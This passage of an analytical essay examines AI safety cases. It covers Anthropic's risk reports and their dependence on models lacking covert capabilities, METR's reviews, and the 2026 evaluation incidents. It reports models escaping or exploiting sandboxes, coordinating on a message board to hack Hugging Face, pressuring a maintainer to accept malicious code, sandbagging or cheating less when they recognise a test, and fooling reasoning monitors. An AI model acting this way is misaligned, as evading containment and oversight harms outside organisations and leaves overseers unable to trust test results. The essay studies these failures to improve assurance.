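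Several weaker pieces of evidence can reach the target together, since two with ratios of 3.5 multiply to about 12. This works only if the schemers that slip past one would not also slip past the other. Bloomfield and Rushby give a general formula, in which a second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. A second round of similar tests adds little, because after the first round its results would be expected even if the claim were false. Examining the model's internal workings might add more, provided that a model that fools the tests does not also fool this method.

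A developer can also accept the 3 percent chance of scheming and limit what a scheming model could do. If safeguards stop 11 out of 12 schemers from causing harm, the chance of harm from scheming is 3 percent divided by 12, or 0.25 percent. RobotCorp takes this route with a far stricter target of 1 in 40,000, so its safeguards could fail against only one schemer in 1,200. Even if each schemer made only one attempt, the safeguards would have to stop about 3,600 planted acts of sabotage without a miss to show this with 95 percent confidence, and the planted acts would have to be as hard to catch as real ones. If the code checks and the robots' physical limits failed independently, each could fail about once in 35 attempts, which is much easier to test. The argument would then depend mostly on that independence, as it did for Ariane 5's two guidance units.

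Aviation suggests that very high assurance is possible. Regulators expect critical failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and testing a single system for that long would take about 115,000 years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers instead start from strong confidence in the design. If they are 95 percent sure that a system has no critical faults, each period of flying without a failure supports a prediction of failure-free flight for about ten times as long.

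Even a developer who is 97 percent sure that its model is not scheming cannot rely on the aviation method. That method assumes that any fault will show up in ordinary operation at a roughly steady rate, but a scheming model can delay misbehaving. Confidence in an aircraft also depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has for a frontier model.

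Greenblatt also objects that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. On that view, a case that misses its target can still be useful, as long as the developer leaves the top claim marked as unsupported and makes a smaller decision, as RobotCorp did.

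## Anthropic's risk reports: many claims resting on one assumption

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published safety arguments about real models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, might later require. It assesses whether Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rates this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

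The pilot also set conditions under which its conclusion would carry over to later models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the company had already released when the pilot came out, did not. The pilot therefore gave no assurance about those two models, as readers could tell from the conditions. Inferring that they were dangerous would be denying the antecedent.

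Two documents followed in February 2026: Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers other dangers as well. Both build the case against sabotage from the same claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, and with how training works, gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. An alignment assessment, a set of tests for hidden or harmful goals, found no dangerous and coherent ones.
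3. The model is unable to undermine that assessment.

The third claim is about the evidence for the second. If Opus 4.6 could have undermined the assessment, a good result would have meant little. Anthropic's argument drew on the model's unreliability at complex tasks, and also had to address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged its risk still "very low" but higher than for previous models. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the wording in several places. One correction explained that attackers hired to probe the monitoring system had probed one key component rather than the full system, so the same evidence now supported a narrower claim.

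### Eight claims and a formula

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July 2026. Its argument about misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall and which Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. The computation need not be observable, so testers cannot rule out misalignment by observation alone.

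The argument has eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3.
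7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate it and limit its behaviour. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of inputs and so should show up in training or testing. It is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, which include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping from Anthropic's computers and interfering with decisions in major governments.

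Claims 2 to 6 supply the values for a formula. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The covered risk is the sum:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{kinds}} P(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{expected harm} \times \text{fraction unmitigated}.$$

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Fraction unmitigated |
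|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (claim 4) | Covered by claim 4 | Low (claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 address two things the sum leaves out, unlisted pathways and deliberately introduced misalignment.

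The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the factors. Nobody can measure them directly, so Anthropic argues for a rough level for each. Most of these levels depend on Claim 1, which does not appear in the formula.

### How the other claims use Claim 1

Suppose Anthropic tests a model for months and finds no sign of serious misalignment. If the model can't hide misalignment, this is good evidence that there is none. But a model that can hide it might produce the same results whether or not it is misaligned, so the results are good evidence only if Claim 1 is true.

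Claim 3 repeatedly depends on Claim 1. Anthropic gives four reasons to think that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One is that it never found any in earlier models, which were trained similarly. This assumes that the earlier models could not hide it either. The assumption is more plausible for weaker models, so the reason has some force, but the newer model may be better at hiding misalignment.

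The next reason comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting behaviour was not subtle, which suggests that testers would also notice misalignment that arose by accident. But these experiments mainly show what visible misalignment looks like, so they are weak evidence that testers would notice a subtler kind. Anthropic says only that this experience makes pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely", whereas its full claim is that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

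Anthropic also argues that its training was unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, and that its alignment assessment would have found serious problems. The argument about training depends least on Claim 1, because it concerns how misalignment arises rather than whether anyone would notice it. The argument about the assessment depends heavily on Claim 1, as it did in February.

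Claim 4 has the same kinds of support as claim 3, but weaker, since testers are more likely to miss behaviour that occurs only in rare conditions. Mowshowitz objects to the distinction between the two kinds of misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it could behave badly across almost all of its real work and well in every test. This seems to count as context-dependent misalignment under Anthropic's definitions, so claim 3 would still hold. Ruling out the problem would then depend entirely on claim 4, in which Anthropic is less confident.

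The other claims use Claim 1 in smaller ways. Anthropic thinks the known misbehaviour of its models is mostly aimed at completing the task at hand, and therefore does limited harm. But if a model could hide its worst conduct, people would see only the milder kind. For most harms from internal use, Claim 5 depends on four steps: a model would need several attempts, some would happen where Anthropic is watching, staff or software would notice at least one, and the company could then act in time. The third step fails if the model can conceal what it is doing. Claim 8 rests partly on the argument that somebody who engineered misalignment would struggle to get it past Anthropic's monitoring.

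Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims depend on this assumption. Its list of limitations begins with "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", and two of the other three limitations also concern things that testers might miss. According to Mowshowitz, a later passage about the future acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. He agrees, but complains that Anthropic concedes several objections this way without changing its conclusions.

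Even if Claim 1 is true, relying on a clean record also requires assuming that people look in the right places and recognise what they find. In the test incidents of July 2026, Anthropic discovered some of its models' actions only in a later review, although nothing suggests that the models had hidden them.

### Does the evidence for Claim 1 assume Claim 1?

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests. Broadly, the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising the purpose of their actions, and misbehaving rarely enough to avoid notice. A model that lacks all of these skills would find it very hard to deceive its overseers for long.

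Mowshowitz notes that these are results "in evals", which he likens to medical results in mice. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and sandbag. The hacking template's inability argument had the same weakness, but here the tests measure the skill that would let the model fake its result.

This makes the evidence partly circular. Its remaining value depends on how likely a covertly capable model is to recognise the tests. The next table uses invented figures and assumes a model that recognises the tests always fakes a poor score.

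| What the model is like | Before the tests | Chance of a poor score | After a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks strong covert capabilities | 90% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Has them, but does not recognise the tests | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Has them and recognises the tests | 2% | 100% | 2.2% |

The tests cut the doubt about Claim 1 from 10 percent to 2.6 percent. Nearly all of the remaining doubt is in the last row, and repeating the tests a hundred times would not reduce it. Reducing the doubt below 2.2 percent requires evidence that does not depend on the model being fooled.

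An experiment in the August report shows that evaluation awareness can change a measurement. As Mowshowitz describes it, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward in each task, by cheating if necessary. The trained model cheated often on a set of coding problems called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the same problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. Before this training, the model cheated about as often whether or not the problems were presented as a test.

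A developer who ran only the labelled test would have badly underestimated how much this model cheats. The result is mildly reassuring because the model wrote down its reason, and a person reading the transcript would have seen it. But in other trials, the model often tried to conceal its cheating when it knew someone would check. Researchers had trained this model to behave badly, and its results are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 or Model 2 recognises a test.

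Written reasoning is weaker evidence if training has shaped it, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it regardless of what the model is computing internally. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading during training on a considerable scale.

A trend across models could help, because it doesn't depend on the newest model showing its full ability in tests. If covert skills grow gradually, some earlier model should have been skilled enough to score on the tests but not yet able to hide its skills, so testers would have seen scores rise before the scores became unreliable. But Anthropic also lists the limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

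Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, and published the review. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that models may have learned to do well on whatever the assessment measures. People can check that criticism on its merits, whoever makes it. Praise from Claude would have been much weaker evidence, since a model with strong covert capabilities could also have written it. This is the problem of the two AI systems that vouch for each other, and here the reviewer and the models under review come from the same developer.

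### One doubt is not five doubts

When several claims share an assumption, their chances of being false are not independent. Suppose, for simplicity, that five claims depend only on Claim 1, that they all fail whenever it does, and that it has a 5 percent chance of being false.

| | If the five doubts were independent | With one shared doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim fails | 23 percent | 5 percent |
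| All five fail | About 3 in 10 million | 5 percent |

Treating the doubts as independent makes an argument that needs all five claims look weaker than it is, but it makes one in which each claim is a backup for the others look far too strong. Ariane 5's engineers made the second mistake when they treated failures of its two guidance units as independent.

Anthropic's formula is open to the second mistake because it multiplies three factors. Multiplying is correct if each factor takes account of the others. It gives the wrong result if someone estimates the factors separately, with a modest allowance in each for Claim 1 being false, and then multiplies them. Here are illustrative figures for one kind of misalignment, where "harm" is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

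| Factor | If Claim 1 is true (95% likely) | If Claim 1 is false (5% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Harm | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Fraction unmitigated | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Product | 0.01% | 9% | |

The probability of misalignment is higher in the second column because a clean test record no longer counts for much. Multiplying the three averages gives a risk of 0.033 percent, or about 1 in 3,000. The right method is to work out each column first and then average the products:

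$$0.95 \times 0.01\% + 0.05 \times 9\% \approx 0.46\%.$$

That is about 1 in 220, about 14 times the other answer. All three factors get worse together when Claim 1 is false, which the averages don't show. Claim 1 has only a 5 percent chance of being false, but that case accounts for about 98 percent of the total.

So it matters where a developer puts its effort. On these figures, halving the doubt about Claim 1 would roughly halve the risk, whereas improving the safeguards that work only against models with weak covert skills, enough to halve the unmitigated fraction in the first column, would reduce the risk by about 1 percent.

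The August report rates its factors in words and gives no such table, so readers outside Anthropic can't tell whether its overall rating allows for this. An author who rates three factors "low" may conclude that the combined risk is very low, but that conclusion depends on the reasons for the three ratings being separate.

### Safeguards that might survive without Claim 1

A proof by cases would solve the problem by showing that the risk is acceptable even if Claim 1 is false. The mitigation claims seem like the natural place to argue this, since they are meant to limit harm from misalignment that exists.

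Claim 5 does not supply it, because much of its argument depends on problems being noticed. Claim 6 is the one that addresses pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to find, but Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and Mowshowitz doubts even that. If the company missed pervasive misalignment, it badly misunderstood the model and would probably miss the resulting harm as well.

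Some safeguards do not depend on recognising bad intentions. A model without access to a computer cannot sabotage that computer, however well it hides its plans. Alongside monitoring, Anthropic lists sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a model's actions, and protection of the model's weights. If such barriers cut the unmitigated fraction in the right-hand column from 90 percent to 9 percent, the total risk in the example would fall from 0.46 percent to about 0.05 percent.

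But barriers need their own safety argument. Anthropic acknowledges that a sandbox might be misconfigured. Barriers also do little to block some of the pathways, because a model that helps with safety research must have access to that research.

The remaining possibility is that the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even in secret. Anthropic partly relies on this to support claim 4. A model would have to get many things right to complete any of the eight pathways, and Anthropic believes current models cannot. This argument might hold even if claim 1 failed, because a model that can conceal a plan may still be unable to execute it.

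This argument also assumes that the models have not hidden how able they are, but here the evidence goes beyond tests. Anthropic trains its models intensively to be useful, and thousands of people rely on them for long and difficult work. A model that hid its general competence would have to hide it from all these users, and during training that rewards competence. That is much less plausible than a model hiding a few specialised skills in a few recognisable tests. The argument's main weakness is that it won't hold indefinitely, because each new model is better at long and difficult work than the last.

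Claim 7 also assumes that the list of eight pathways leaves out nothing important. Anthropic says that it thought carefully and that these are the routes it found. Mowshowitz replies that a company that lists eight threats and explains how it handled them has learned little about a ninth, because it designed its defences with the list in view. He compares this to judging a student on questions the student had already seen. He would also have included incidental harm, which an AI agent does while pursuing some other end. Anthropic's argument covers only intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code.

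### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

This reason is slightly odd, because the eight pathways do not include hacking as a danger in itself. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. On that reading, the incidents mattered as evidence about the assumptions. In the example above, if a fairly harmless incident raised the doubt about Claim 1 from 1 percent to 5 percent, the total risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 0.46 percent, even though the model and its safeguards had not changed.

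Mowshowitz notes that the overall rating could hardly have stayed at "very low" in any case. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. "Very low" can then describe only the part of the risk that claims 2 to 6 cover. He would rate the overall risk "medium", but he knows of no strict definition that separates the three ratings, and without one it is hard to say who is right.

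### METR's reviews

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of each main report. Several times, it has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

The clearest case concerns a different danger. The February report also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, in AI or any other field. The argument went roughly like this:

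1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. If it cannot do that, then it cannot automate research in any field.
3. So the risk from automated research is very low.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, line 1 rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company had tests of autonomous work, but the models had begun to score so well on most of them that the results were no longer very informative.

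In May 2026 METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even 16 real and unanimous answers would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with one in six of the staff disagreeing. The staff also share an employer and answered the same questions, so if one of them made a mistake, others are likely to have made it too.

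METR also objected to the step from line 2 to line 3, because AI could speed up research considerably before it fully automated any field, and that acceleration might be dangerous too.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. By May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for some time, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. The assurance therefore came from METR's evidence, most of which did not exist when Anthropic published the report.

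By August Anthropic had a more direct measurement. The CoBench benchmark tests whether a model can find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview could already do reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

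METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, while Anthropic thought they had not. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, compared with the pace before AI began to help. Anthropic's policy is also conditional. The company plans to complete certain protections by the time its models reach the threshold, so if they had reached it by mid-July, those protections were already due.

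Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

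Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models are probably not misaligned in the relevant ways, and because it would probably catch them if they were. METR's reviewers accept the rating without relying much on either point. They consider the risk low because a misaligned model could not yet do enough harm. Their argument depends less on Claim 1 and, for the reasons above, is probably the stronger one in 2026, but it will not stay that way. If the next model is much more capable, the reviewers' main reason will weaken at once, and the rating will then depend on the part of the argument that they found inadequate.

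### What redactions hide

Anthropic removes some passages from its reports before publishing them. In the pilot, it said that some of the removed text would increase the risk of misuse and some would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both reasons are reasonable. A detailed public account of how a company monitors its models could also help a person or a later model evade that monitoring.

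The eight claims and the formula are public, so anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from them. But the evidence for the claims has gaps, so outsiders have to take much of the argument's soundness on trust, especially for Claim 1, where the evidence is about oversight itself.

Reviewers with more access can partly make up for this. METR and an internal stress-testing team saw all the text redacted from the pilot report, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on unpublished material. For the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received unpublished evidence, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

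The October review shows why this access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who reasoned carefully from the public evidence would have been more confident than the reviewers were. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

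Anthropic redacted far more of the work on automated research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. The redactions leave readers with little means of checking the conclusions. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are quite unsure how to combine it. Another expert might well have read the same material differently.

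The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of auditing such documents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but "unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "low" have no agreed meanings, and it would be hard to name an observation, other than catching a model in the act, that would prove Claim 1 false.

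METR negotiated one improvement. Under the terms of the November work, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which of METR's conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see.

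## The 2026 test incidents: safety that depended on containment

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. For these tests it switches off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, since otherwise it would be measuring the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had been uncontained for months. Related assumptions failed at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Incidents of this kind contributed to the higher risk rating in Anthropic's August report.

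"Safe only if contained" makes containment a necessary condition, so a test that isn't contained isn't safe. To justify running a test, Anthropic also needs the converse, that a contained test is safe. This is plausible, because a model that can't reach anything outside a practice network can damage only that network. But neither conditional gives any reason to think that a particular test is contained.

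### An open connection that nobody had checked

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. A company called Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither knew.

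On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything.

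The safety argument for these tests assumed that nothing inside the test environment could reach the internet. Either company could have checked this before the first run by trying to open a connection from inside. Neither company checked thoroughly enough to find the fault. Similarly, at each stage of testing on Ariane 5, engineers left the trajectory to be checked at another stage.

Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random 1 percent sample has about a 6 percent chance of including any of them, and a 10 percent sample has about a 47 percent chance. The thousands of harmless runs were not evidence of containment either, since a run can be harmless even when the connection is open.

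### A gap in the search

Anthropic's review also depended on the assumption that the 141,006 transcripts included every run with internet access, but the AI agents Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts quickly had missed a set. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The earliest known failure had therefore happened three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

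The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is good evidence that the search works, just as catching planted actions is good evidence that a monitor works. It is weaker evidence about incidents that look different, especially those whose transcripts include arguments that nothing is wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents from July. The monitors missed the worst one because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Such a monitor can be honest and see every action yet still fail to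 report the harmful one, contrary to line 2 of the monitor argument.

All four incidents happened in evaluations that the same partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. That is right about the containment, which failed for a shared reason, but less convincing about the models, whose behaviour Anthropic judged more harshly as it investigated.

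### OpenAI: containment that the models broke

OpenAI's sandbox, by contrast, was closed. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July, it described a highly isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for installing software packages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The models still escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test.

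The antecedent was "no model can get from the sandbox to the internet", and OpenAI had evidence for it. But that evidence could not settle whether the sandbox would hold against a more capable model that searched much harder for a way out. A model under test may look for a way to make the safety argument's assumption false, and it may do so merely because that would help it reach a solution. This differs from the Ariane 5 failure, where the horizontal bias value exceeded the limit of a 16-bit integer without any search for that limit.

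The argument that a sandbox makes a hacking test safe is circular. It assumes the model isn't skilled enough to break out of that sandbox, but the purpose of the test is to find out how skilled the model is. The sandbox's record with earlier models helps only to the extent that the new one is similar.

OpenAI had also assumed that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. In May, one agent left a note for others in the package service, and agents gradually turned the service into a message board. Three investigators, two from METR and one working for Redwood Research, studied what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used the board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200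 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Running many agents at once makes it more likely that at least one escapes. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents escapes is then about 70 percent, even if they never communicate. If they share a message board, the first agent to escape can also tell the others how. An assurance case based on tests of one agent at a time would miss both effects.

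OpenAI could have learned of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, a team there saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who responded closed a known hole and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The tests resumed, and on 8 July agents regained internet access and rebuilt the board. They broke into Hugging Face over the next few days, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July.

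In Assurance 2.0 terms, the sighting in May was a confirmed defeater, so the claim that the sandbox was closed should have counted as unsupported from then on. Repairing one hole did not restore support for the claim. The existing test result was enough to show this, but the people relying on the sandbox needed a reliable way to learn of it.

Part of the monitoring was also within the models' reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. A developer who counts monitoring as a second, independent barrier needs evidence that a model that escapes the sandbox can't also tamper with the monitoring.

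### AISI: relying on the model to stay within scope

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI, which tests models for the British government, had given the models internet access because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with them, and attackers have the internet. Virtual machines isolated the models from AISI's other systems, but nothing prevented them from reaching the public. The safety of outsiders therefore depended on the antecedent "a model with internet access will use it only for the task".

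Between 25 and 28 July this proved false in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

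AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction. OpenAI had published its first account on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, which gave AISI a recent reason to revisit the judgement.

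A rehearsal in a fully simulated setting could have exposed the problem beforehand. If Mythos 5 had misbehaved as often there as in the real test, and runs were independent, ten rehearsals would have had about a 90 percent chance of showing it. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, but even if they all behaved alike, that result could not rule out a failure rate of one run in fifteen at the usual 95 percent confidence.

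### What the organisations changed

| Organisation | Who could verify the antecedent | What check, and when | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular and Anthropic | Try to reach the internet from inside, before the first run | Isolation checks before every evaluation; live monitoring that blocks attempts to leave |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's research and security teams | Attack the sandbox with models as capable as those under test, before the test; follow up the sighting in late May | More isolated sandboxes; continuous simulated attacks; rules on who can stop a run |
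| AISI | AISI | Rehearse in simulation, before giving each new model internet access | Finer controls on internet access, which staff must now justify; live monitoring |

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made the three changes it promised after the incident and was resuming most of its evaluations. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It had such monitors before but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

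Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. One practice addresses the circularity of hacking tests by having the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester tells the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This is a sensible way to use the model's skill as evidence about the sandbox, but it still assumes that the outer sandbox contains the model and that the model tries its best, so sandbagging would undermine it.

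Another of the practices is to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter is a claim about the environment, and if that claim is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open, so, as in a proof by cases, the tester doesn't need to know which case holds, although the model still has to obey.

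Testers should also confirm that every challenge has a permitted solution. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. An apparent lack of permitted solutions can't fully explain the rule-breaking, since AISI's agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

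AISI (2026) says evaluation environments should prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected". This replaces an assumption about what a model is willing to do with one about what it is able to do. OpenAI made an assumption of the second kind, and it proved false, so the replacement is an improvement only if someone tests the environment against each new model.

### What the models' behaviour shows

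In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It explained that Claude's prompt said there was no internet access, so Claude inferred that anything that looked like the internet was part of the simulation. The inference is valid, but the premise was false, and at some point the evidence should have counted against it. After further analysis, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation because it had drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

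In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during that run, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way in its reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and edited what it saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45 percent of replays with or without that evidence. Only a line stating that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder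 of the task's scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if three steps came between them.

These results show that a safety argument for Mythos 5 cannot rely on the model stopping when it has good evidence that its target is real. AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion separately, using simulated versions of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes everything as a simulation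 in its reasoning.

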